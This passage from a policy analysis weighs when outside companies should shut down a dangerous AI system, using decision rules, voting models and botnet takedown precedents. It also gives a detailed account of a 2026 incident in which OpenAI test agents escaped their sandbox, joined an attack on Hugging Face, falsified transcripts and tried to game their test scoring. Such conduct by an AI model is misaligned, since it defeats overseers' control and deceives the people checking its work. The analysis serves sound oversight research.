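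Measurable thresholds also help when there is little time. The criteria in the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms include whether a failure has affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted over 24 hours. A duty engineer can check that, but can't be expected to work out whether an agent has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which is one of the AI Act's tests.

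The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed gaps in both laws. A California emergency official told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had died or been injured, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. In Europe, the Article 55 duties begin only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53.

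A stronger reporting law would give outsiders better information. Even under a perfect law, though, they would have to decide when to shut a system down by comparing the danger it poses with the harm that shutting it down would cause.

### A simple decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that a system will cause serious harm if nobody intervenes, and *L* the size of the loss. Outsiders who do nothing can expect to lose *p* × *L* on average. If they act, they avert a share *r* of the loss, but they also impose a cost *C*, which includes collateral harm and which somebody pays even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Their expected loss is then *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* + *C*. Acting is better when

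*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*). This is ordinary expected-value reasoning. It doesn't come from Gomez and colleagues or from the reporting laws.

Suppose an agent might do $10 billion of damage, a shutdown would prevent half of it, and the shutdown would cost $200 million. The outsiders should act if the probability of harm is above 4%. If they delay until a shutdown would prevent only a tenth of the damage, the threshold rises to 20%. Once a shutdown would prevent no more than 2%, it costs at least as much as it saves, even if the harm is certain.

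Whether outsiders should wait for better evidence depends on how quickly *r* falls. Suppose that waiting three hours would show for certain whether the danger is real, but would cut *r* from 0.5 to 0.1. In billions of dollars, acting now gains 5*p* − 0.2 on average. Waiting gains 0.8*p*, because the outsiders would then act only if the danger was real, averting $1 billion of damage at a cost of $0.2 billion. Acting now is better whenever *p* is above about 4.8%, even though waiting would bring certainty. But if the same three hours cut *r* only to 0.45, they should wait unless *p* is above about 29%.

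An agent that is copying itself to new machines resembles the first case, while one slowly working through a list of targets from a single building is closer to the second.

The cost of the measure matters just as much. If blocking the agent's traffic for a few hours cost $20 million and prevented the same half of the damage, a 0.4% chance of that damage would justify it. Outsiders can therefore take a cheap, reversible measure on evidence far too weak to justify a shutdown.

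Uncertainty about the target lowers *r*. If the outsiders are only half sure they have found the right machines, the share of harm they can expect to avert falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the threshold doubles from 4% to 8%. An intervention can also make things worse, for instance by alerting a malicious deployer, who then moves the system. In that case *r* is negative, and no probability of harm is high enough to justify intervening.

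The rule's obvious moral weakness is that it adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it would justify ruining the pharmacy to save the hospitals a slightly larger sum. It also requires numbers that nobody will know precisely on a Saturday night, and several companies estimating *p* separately will get different answers. But applying it requires people to state their assumptions, and a disagreement about *r* is easier to resolve than one about whether the situation is "serious".

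### When the possible loss is enormous

The rule breaks down when *L* is very large. Suppose someone warns that a system could cause $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year. With *r* at 0.5 and *C* at $200 million, outsiders should act under the rule if the probability is above one in 250,000.

Almost any accusation would pass that test. Even a competitor's memo or an anonymous email with a plausible story might be enough. Under the rule, outsiders should shut the system down if the probability of disaster is one in 250,000 but not if it is one in 25 million, and no engineer can tell those probabilities apart by looking at server logs. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades someone to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

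The same argument can also justify never acting. Someone could assign a tiny probability to the shutdown itself causing a catastrophe, perhaps by disabling something vital or provoking a nuclear-armed state. A rule that can support either conclusion, depending on which unlikely scenario people consider, is not useful.

Outsiders therefore need a minimum standard of evidence that applies however large the possible loss is. A minimum probability *p* isn't enough, because anyone who wants a shutdown can quote a higher one. It's better to set a standard for the evidence, which other people can check.

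A reasonable standard would require that somebody has observed this particular system causing harm or escaping its restrictions, not just predicted that systems of its kind might. At least two organisations should have separate records of the activity that don't come from the deployer's logs, which may be false. The evidence should also connect the activity to the specific accounts or machines the outsiders want to stop. No existing framework sets this standard for AI shutdowns, so it is a proposal, and reasonable people might prefer a different one.

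A serious objection to any such minimum is that the most dangerous system might hide well and leave little evidence until too late. The standard will sometimes prevent an intervention that would have been right. But it restricts only the use of force against someone else's system. With weaker evidence, outsiders can still investigate, warn one another, protect their own networks and prepare to act. These steps have few downsides, so the decision rule supports them even when the probability of danger is low.

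### What OpenAI and Hugging Face knew, and when

The Hugging Face breach is a good test of whether anyone would have such evidence in time. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

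The main dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in an OpenAI training run reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team notices disallowed internet access at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
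| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server, and takes it offline | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and agents reach the internet again a day later | OpenAI doesn't detect this until later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects an intrusion by AI agents, but not whose they are |
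| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach, having told law enforcement | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Neither company has made the connection |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about activity in its own network, and responders begin stopping the tests | OpenAI, which still sees no link to Hugging Face |
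| 20 July | The two companies compare their findings and discover the link | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

Early accounts gave a different impression. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. Its monitoring did raise the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own network and came almost a week after the agents had finished their activity at Hugging Face. KQED reported that the attackers carried out more than 17,000 actions "in a matter of hours". Hugging Face's later forensic timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), spreads about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face's analysis of the actions, rather than the actions themselves, took hours. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report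 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), written with OpenAI's findings available, traces the lead-up to the attack back to May.

Most of what is known about OpenAI's internal warnings still comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators had unusually good access to the agents' transcripts, but OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and their remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remains an open question.

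### Detecting the danger

By 5 July at the latest, OpenAI had evidence that would satisfy the loss-of-control trigger in the eight criteria. Its agents had taken over a server on its own network. This was six days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and no outsider knew about it. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", meaning that the developer usually sees the danger first and has the least reason to report it.

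The decision on 27 June looks poor in hindsight, and it also seems poor given what OpenAI's staff knew at the time. Stopping a test run costs little. Suppose it would have cost $1 million in lost research, an escape might have done $50 million of damage, and stopping would have prevented 90% of that damage. OpenAI should then have stopped the run if the probability of harm was above about 2.2%. An alert from a monitoring tool that produces many false alarms might not justify a probability that high on its own. But the staff had investigated and found the agents using an internal server to reach other parts of the network, which seems enough to put the probability comfortably above 2.2%.

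OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. It now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In effect, the people who want to continue have to prove that it is safe. OpenAI also says that its new monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it's easier to design a monitor for an incident after it has happened.

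This rule suits a company pausing its own experiments, where *C* is small, but it would be a bad rule for outsiders. If a cloud company had to disconnect any customer that could not disprove an accusation within half an hour, rivals and pranksters would soon make false accusations to get customers disconnected.

The incident also shows why outsiders shouldn't rely on records that a system can alter. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications it saw were small, but the agents were trying to deceive the people or software that would later check their work.

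### Identifying the source

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly released one. It had also lost time because the commercial models it first asked to analyse the attack couldn't tell a defender from an attacker and refused. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly released model, on its own machines.

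A coalition that rushed to shut down the apparent source of the attack could have targeted the wrong machine. The agents were working through a machine that belonged to an uninvolved customer of the cloud company Modal. Disconnecting it might have slowed the attack while harming that customer, but the agents would have kept running at OpenAI.

Investigators still disagree somewhat about the agents' purpose. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system. Hugging Face didn't need to settle this to defend itself, which supports Gomez and colleagues' decision to leave out intent.

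The two companies solved the problem on 20 July by comparing notes. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It also reported that its own investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same outside account. Several matches between two separate sets of records are very good evidence, and would easily meet the minimum standard.

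It came a week late, though. Hugging Face had removed the agents from its own systems, but this did not stop OpenAI from running more of them. On 19 July, agents in further tests broke deeper into OpenAI's own network. METR also found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons it could not determine, so the attack on Hugging Face may have been fading before the defenders finished their work.

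Faster sharing would have helped more than a lower standard of evidence. If Hugging Face had privately sent the major developers a list of the stolen credentials and suspicious accounts on 13 July, OpenAI could have searched its own systems for them. The comparison took less than a day on 20 July, though it is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have found them as quickly a week earlier.

### Negligence or a rogue system?

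Many commentators reject the idea that an AI system went rogue. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley said that any failure lay with the people who designed the test, relaxed the normal controls and underestimated the models. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* likewise blames sloppiness at OpenAI. Security researchers cited in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* considered the attack loud, old-fashioned and stoppable. An article in Lawfare observes that OpenAI's first account described models so capable that they broke out of the test environment, rather than negligence or a badly configured environment, so the apology also served as an advertisement.

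Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. He says that if a Chinese company's model had done the same thing, it would have caused an international crisis.

OpenAI's technical report supports the charge of negligence more than the company's first statement did. OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July. It restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, and its senior responders had not understood that the agents were communicating. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

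But the agents' behaviour was still out of the ordinary, despite the negligence. Some of the flaws they exploited were previously unknown, and METR found that some agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. This was loss of control by the definition adopted earlier, because human oversight no longer adequately constrained the agents. Whether Hugging Face should have cut them off hardly depends on what caused the failure, although the cause matters a great deal for liability.

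This incident matters more for deciding whether outsiders should try a warning first. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests within six hours of the alert on 19 July. If Hugging Face had known whom to call on 13 July, a phone call might have been enough. But on 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had looked at evidence from their own network and let the test continue, so a caller would have needed more than a suspicion to persuade them.

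## Why might nobody act, or one actor act on a false alarm?

Weighing the danger against the harm a shutdown would do is hard even for one company. When several companies could act, they can fail as a group even if each reasons well. Each may leave the job to the others, and nobody acts. Or, if any of them can act alone, the one that most overestimates the danger may shut the system down on a false alarm, whatever the others think.

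### Waiting for someone else

If an AI agent is attacking ten companies and any one of them could stop it for all ten, each would prefer that another company do it, because whoever acts pays for the engineers' time and risks a lawsuit. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced a model of this situation and connected it with the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described among bystanders in emergencies.

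Let *b* be what each company gains if somebody stops the agent, and *c* the cost of stopping it, with *c* smaller than *b*. A company that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A company that waits gets *b* unless all the others wait too. If each of *N* companies waits with probability *q*, waiting is worth *b* × (1 − *q*^(*N*−1)) on average. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all the companies follow the same strategy and none would gain by changing it, acting and waiting must be worth the same. That makes *q*^(*N*−1) equal to *c*/*b*, so the chance that all of them wait is

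*q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1))

If a company loses a fifth as much by acting as it gains, it always acts when it is alone. With two companies, the chance that nobody acts is 4%. With five it is 13%, and with ten about 17%, because each of the ten waits 84% of the time. On average each company gets *b* − *c*, the same as if it had acted at once, so it gains nothing from the others' presence.

In experiments, people do somewhat better than the formula predicts. According to the summary in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but larger groups usually don't fail more often. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker (2019), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had people play only once, in groups of 3 to about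 100, and found no consistent effect of group size even on how often individuals volunteered. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why capable outsiders might wait than for predicting how often they will.

However, the model is too optimistic in assuming that each company gains more from stopping the agent than it loses. When the agent attacks hospitals on a Saturday night, most of the benefit of stopping it goes to the hospitals, while the cloud company loses a customer and may have to defend itself in court. If *c* is larger than *b* for every company, none of them will act, however few there are.

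Some obvious remedies don't work very well. In the model in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012), any number of people can offer to help and only one of them has to do the job, but the chance that nobody acts still rises with the size of the group. Letting the companies watch one another may just lead each to wait for another to act. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) analyses a version in which each player chooses how long to hold out in the hope that someone else will go first, and the delay harms everyone. While the companies wait, an agent could get into several more hospitals.

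Deciding beforehand who should act works better. The game also has *N* equilibria in which exactly one player acts, but Diekmann (1993) points out that players usually can't reach them without coordination, which a rota would provide. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) calls a procedure "diffusion-free" if it never leaves two parties responsible for the same outcome, and a rota with one company on duty nearly meets that standard. The other companies could agree to share the costs of the one on duty, so that being on duty is not a punishment.

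### When nobody can succeed alone

A rota is not enough if the companies have to move together. On the Saturday night, neither the developer, the cloud company nor the network provider can stop the agent alone. A company that moves first may bear the full burden, achieve nothing and warn a malicious deployer. Each would act if it were sure the others would too, which makes this an *assurance problem*.

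Let *x* be the probability that each of the other companies will do its part. If success requires all *N* companies, acting is worthwhile only when *b* × *x*^(*N*−1) is greater than *c*, so *x* has to exceed (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)). With *c*/*b* at 0.2 again, *x* has to exceed 20% for two companies, about 45% for three, and about 84% for ten. Ten companies that were each 80% sure of every other would therefore not act, even though all of them wanted to.

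de Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, separates AI problems that depend mainly on one actor's effort from those that require many, and also separates coordination problems from real conflicts of interest. An assurance problem requires many actors but involves little conflict, so good communication can go a long way. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see a similar "trust dilemma" in the race to build superintelligence, in which states prefer joint restraint but will race if they expect others to. Their remedy is verification. Companies in an emergency have an easier version of this task, since each can promise to act at an agreed minute provided that the others confirm they are ready.

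Both problems can arise in the same emergency. One volunteer has to alert the other companies and arrange a call, and then all the companies have to act.

### One mistaken company is enough

So far this section has assumed that the danger is real. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers the opposite case, in which acting would be a mistake but any member of a group can do it alone. Each member estimates the value of acting, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody's estimate is far too high. This *unilateralist's curse* can occur even if nobody is selfish or reckless. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm.

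If each of *N* companies has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding that a harmless system is dangerous, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For five companies with a 10% false-alarm rate each, the chance is 41%. If three of the five have to agree before anyone acts, the chance of acting on a false alarm falls to about 0.9%.

The two failures call for opposite remedies. Protecting outsiders from lawsuits, for example, would make them less likely to wait for one another, but it would also reduce the legal risk of acting on a false alarm. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of a group should discount their own judgement, because whoever is about to act alone is probably the member most optimistic about acting. In one of their examples, the estimated value needed to justify acting nearly doubles when the group grows from two members to four. This is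 good advice for a company that is eager to act, but it also gives a company that hopes somebody else will act a respectable excuse to wait.

The cost of acting is a fair guide to which failure is more likely. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, contrasts two responses to climate change. Cutting emissions is so expensive that countries "free-ride" on one another, but spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere is so cheap that one frightened country could become a "free driver" and do it for everybody. Similarly, outsiders are likely to do too little if they would have to cut off a good customer, and too much if they only have to block traffic from someone they don't do business with. A company that would profit from the shutdown is the most likely to act on a false alarm.

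An essay called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support this suspicion of people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede the point and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successes may be more memorable, and that other pressures may once have made people too deferential. For AI emergencies, it matters more that Ellsberg disclosed information and didn't disable anything. His example is a good reason to let any outsider raise the alarm without a vote, but it gives only weak support for letting them shut down someone else's system.

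### What a vote costs

Requiring more votes prevents false alarms, but it also makes the group miss real dangers. If each of *n* members votes for action with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least *k* votes is the sum, for every *j* from *k* to *n*, of

[*n*! ÷ (*j*! × (*n* − *j*)!)] × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*j*)

Here are the results for five members who each recognise a real danger 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI incidents.

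| Votes needed out of five | Chance of acting against a harmless system | Chance of acting against a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 8% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring all five votes instead of three would prevent fewer than one wrongful shutdown in every hundred harmless cases, but it would miss about 61 more real dangers in every hundred. A single company deciding for everyone would have a 10% false-alarm rate and catch 80% of real dangers, so requiring three of five votes is better on both counts.

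*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to four states deciding whether to retaliate against an attack. Across thirteen sets of assumed error rates, requiring two of the four votes led to retaliation in about 92% of cases where it was justified and about 12% of cases where it was not. Of seven ways to weight the votes, giving one state the whole decision did worst.

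Consensus gives every member a veto, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since one overcautious member can block a good action. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) model groups in which a proposal passes unless somebody blocks it, so the member least willing to let a proposal through sets the limit for everyone. In their sample of papers from Antarctic Treaty meetings, members adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38% of proposals for new ones. This may be because new proposals ask for more, but a coalition would still be wise to agree on its shutdown procedure long before it needs one.

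A company that controls an indispensable switch has a veto, whatever the voting rules are. If all three companies on the Saturday night must act, and each acts only if it is convinced, they will stop a real danger 51% of the time. If they have promised to carry out whatever any two of them decide, they will stop it 90% of the time. The chance of acting against a harmless system also rises, from 0.1% to 2.8%, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for most measures.

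The voting rule may also change how people vote. Under unanimity, a vote to act matters only if everyone else has voted to act, and a member who notices this may reason that the others must know something. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that such reasoning can make unanimous juries more likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six and found that many people under unanimity voted to convict against their own evidence, though the groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, answered the criticism by allowing for mistrials and jurors who talk to each other. Outsiders can also talk and vote again, so strategic voting is probably a smaller worry for them than the 33% in the table.

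### When everyone makes the same mistake

These figures assume that the members make mistakes independently, but they may not. For example, each of the five might still have a 10% false-alarm rate, with half of it coming from a monitoring tool they all bought from the same supplier. When the tool fails, all five see a danger that isn't there. The chance that at least three wrongly agree is then about 5.1%, not 0.9%. Requiring all five to agree would only reduce it to 5.0%. Requiring more votes doesn't protect against a shared fault, and it still makes the group more likely to miss real dangers.

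Companies that ask AI models to read their logs may have this problem without knowing it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten openly available AI judges, made from five models with two prompts each, choose the better of two answers to a question. They summarise the value of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ* as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

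With a correlation of 0.21, the ten judges gave about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The same formula puts the three models at about 1.4 independent judges.

Weaker models are not necessarily better judges. The three leading models reached 93% by majority vote, slightly above the 92% of a mixed panel of eleven, even though the panel carried more independent information. Judging answers also differs from investigating a break-in. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same of more accurate models, and of models from the same developer.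 Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as those from one company, so buying from different suppliers may not help much. At least one member should have people examine the raw records.

Sharing data creates a harder problem, because it makes each member of a group better informed but makes their judgments less independent. It is the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose for the unilateralist's curse, and OpenAI and Hugging Face finally identified the source of the July 2026 attack by comparing records. But Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that shared evidence is a common cause of all the votes, so if it is misleading, adding voters won't correct the error. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a basic tension between voters'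 independence and their competence.

Members can keep some independent judgment and still share evidence if each checks its own records and writes down a verdict before they exchange evidence and vote. If the verdicts agreed before the exchange, that agreement is evidence that they are right. If everyone changed their mind after seeing one company's file, the coalition should count that as one piece of evidence.

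### When agreement is suspicious

Deliberate deception is worse than a shared fault because the deceiver can aim for whatever result the voting rule requires. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* examines an extreme response. Under the rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, a unanimous vote to convict in a capital case acquitted the accused. In Dewan's model, a powerful person may control the whole court, which then convicts unanimously whatever the truth, so a single dissent is a sign that the judges were free.

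A small chance that somebody has fooled every member can make a unanimous vote much weaker evidence of danger than a split one. With the error rates in the table, a vote of four to one is about 900 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't. If nobody has fooled the members, a vote of five to none is about 33,000 times as likely. But if there is a 1% chance that somebody has fooled all five into voting yes, regardless of the truth, a vote of five to none is only about 33 times as likely when the danger is real.

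Outsiders shouldn't copy the Sanhedrin's rule. Some emergencies are so plain that five honest companies will all see them, and a clever deceiver could avoid unanimity by leaving one member unpersuaded. It makes more sense to treat quick unanimity as a reason to ask where the evidence came from. Dewan also assumes that any pressure is towards conviction. A rival that wants a competitor shut down would push that way, but an AI system trying to keep running would push towards inaction, like the agent in the Brown example that fed its own firm false logs. In that case, unanimous agreement that nothing is wrong would be suspicious.

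The Sanhedrin also had its most junior judges vote first, before they could defer to their seniors. This rule is easier to adopt. In a coalition, the smallest company could vote first and the largest cloud provider last.

### Setting the number of votes

The right number of votes depends mainly on what the measure costs if it turns out to be a mistake. Take the earlier example of an agent that might do $10 billion of damage, half of which outsiders could prevent, and assume that only 2% of the alarms that reach the coalition are real. With five independent members and the error rates in the table, these rules have the lowest expected loss:

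| Cost of the measure | Votes needed out of five |
|---|---|
| Under $2 million | 1 |
| $2 million to about $70 million | 2 |
| About $70 million to $1.7 billion | 3 |
| $1.7 billion to $4.7 billion | 4 |
| Over $4.7 billion | 5 |

Unanimity is best only when the measure costs almost as much as the damage it would prevent. The coalition needs fewer votes when more of the alarms are real. If 10% are real, two votes are enough for a $200 million shutdown. The error rates behind these results are invented, and they affect the exact boundaries but not the overall pattern. One member should be able to impose a brief, reversible restriction, while a shutdown that would hurt many bystanders should require at least a majority. Whatever the number of votes required, the evidence must also meet a minimum standard, and the coalition must choose its voters well.

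The company on duty should decide whether to impose minor, reversible measures, not whichever member wants to act. Bostrom and colleagues warn that the unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible actions but still wastes resources, and can lead to one party repeatedly undoing what another has done. Giving the decision to one company avoids this and also addresses the volunteer's dilemma. A deputy should take over if that company doesn't respond, but not if it has looked at the evidence and decided against acting. Otherwise either of them could act alone, and the false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to 19%.

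For the larger measures, absent members are a bigger problem than members who disagree. If each of the five members has only a 75% chance of answering the phone in time, the chance that at least three vote to stop a real danger falls from 94% to 68%. If all five votes were required, the chance would be about 8%. Every member therefore needs somebody on call with the authority to vote.

Ending a measure should also be easier than starting it. Weitzman's proposal requires a supermajority to increase the amount of geoengineering but lets a minority reduce it. Similarly, if a very disruptive shutdown takes four votes out of five, two members who change their minds should be able to end it. Less disruptive measures also need a limit, because a one-hour block that the duty company renews all weekend is as disruptive as a shutdown. Each renewal should require as many votes as the total disruption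 so far would justify.

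## What happened when outsiders acted against systems run by others?

No coalition is known to have voted on an AI shutdown under rules like these. But companies and police forces have been interfering with other people's computers for years, mostly to fight botnets. Their record gives some idea of how quickly outsiders can act, whom they harm by mistake and whether the danger comes back.

### Conficker

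On 21 November 2008, a *worm* (a program that copies itself between computers) called Conficker began spreading through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix four weeks earlier, but many people hadn't installed it. Conficker did almost nothing visible, but every day each infected computer generated a list of 250 random-looking domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. Its unknown author needed to register only one of those names to send instructions to the whole network, which soon included millions of computers. Some researchers feared an attack on the internet itself.

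Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists, so they could register the names before its author did. The security company FireEye had already tried this against an earlier botnet, Srizbi. The tactic worked for about two weeks, until FireEye ran short of money and the criminals regained control. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how a coalition took on the larger job of registering Conficker's names.

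The group's members included Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names. The most important were the registries, companies that each manage every name with a particular ending, such as .com. The group began as an email list on 28 January 2009, and its core members met in Atlanta a week later. When Microsoft announced the group on 12 February, nearly twelve weeks after the worm appeared, members had registered every name on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

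The registries acted without an order from any court or government, using the control they already had over their own domains. ICANN waived its usual fees. The group had worried that the Chinese registry might not cooperate, but it agreed quickly.

Four days after the announcement, researchers found a new version of the worm that could receive updates without using the lists. A more thoroughly rewritten version followed later that month. Starting on 1 April, this version would generate 50,000 domain names a day, spread over more than a hundred endings, most of them national. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to help. Most agreed, but a few replied that their national rules forbade it, some wanted a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

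On 1 April the group blocked every name. But nearly a million computers had moved to the new version, some because members had overlooked two names in March. That version also let infected computers pass instructions directly to one another. A week later, the author used this route to install a fake antivirus program that tried to frighten owners into paying.

The coalition did little collateral harm. Members wrongly closed a few legitimate websites and promptly gave them back. Southwest Airlines happened to own one of the domain names on the list for 13 March, and traffic from infected computers could have brought its website down. The airline redirected the name to one of the group's servers in time.

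But the group never eliminated the worm, which members considered their biggest failure. A year after its release, between five and thirteen million computers still carried the older versions, so the group had to keep registering names every day. ICANN's *Conficker Summary Review* (2010) covers nearly a year of containment, and the work continued after that. Members never agreed on when to stop, and some national registries eventually refused to continue blocking names for the newer version.

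The Rendon Group judges the coalition largely successful, but it based this on interviews with 15 members, and core members reviewed the draft. The worm's author may also never have planned anything worse, or the publicity may have scared them off. The study is stronger evidence that competitors can work together for months without orders, as long as they trust one another. That trust weakened as the group grew. By late March, the mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some members suspected that the worm's author was reading it.

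### Emotet

Police took a slower and more secretive approach to Emotet, a botnet that criminal gangs had used since 2014 to get into other people's computers. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine as participants. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated the operation, and DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) reports that German and Dutch investigators led it.

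In January 2021 police seized several hundred Emotet servers at about the same time and searched properties in Ukraine, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*. They had taken over the servers that sent the infected computers their instructions, so they didn't have to guess which domain names the criminals would register next. They then redirected the infected computers to servers under police control, according to The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’*. Through those servers, police also sent them a replacement module that quarantined Emotet and uninstalled it on 25 April.

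None of these accounts mentions harm to bystanders. But the gangs kept using the network during the nearly two years investigators spent mapping it. Emotet was also back by November 2021, about ten months after the seizures.

The two operations suggest a tradeoff between surprising the opponent and protecting the public quickly. The Conficker group worked more or less in the open, and its opponent adapted within days. The police surprised their opponent but left the public exposed for much longer. For an AI agent that could do serious harm in hours, two years of preparation is useless unless it happens before an emergency.

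### The Exchange servers

Police had to change software on innocent people's computers to remove Emotet. The FBI did something similar to organisations' email servers in April 2021.

In January and February, hackers had used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, email software that many organisations run on their own servers. They left behind *web shells*, small pieces of code that let them return. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* links the attacks to Hafnium, a Chinese state group. Microsoft released fixes in March, and on 10 March the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a joint warning. Owners removed thousands of the web shells, but hundreds remained at the end of March, according to a notice from the FBI (2021). The owners of the servers that were still infected were in much the same position as a negligent deployer, although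 some probably didn't know about the web shells.

The Justice Department (2021) obtained a court's permission to remove the web shells itself. Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021) reports that the FBI sent a command through each web shell for the server to delete only that web shell. The FBI also kept a copy of each one.

The FBI removed the web shells without first asking the servers' owners, though it tried to notify them. Its authority ran out on 23 April, ten days after the operation was announced. NetSec.news' *FBI Removes Malicious Web Shells from Hundreds of Corporate Exchange Servers* (2021) reports that this was probably the first such operation since a 2016 change to the rules of criminal procedure made them possible.

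The official statements mention no outages, and there were probably few, because owners had no use for a hacker's back door. But the FBI's caution also meant that it didn't repair the original flaws or remove anything else the hackers had installed, so an owner who still ignored the warning could be hacked again the next day.

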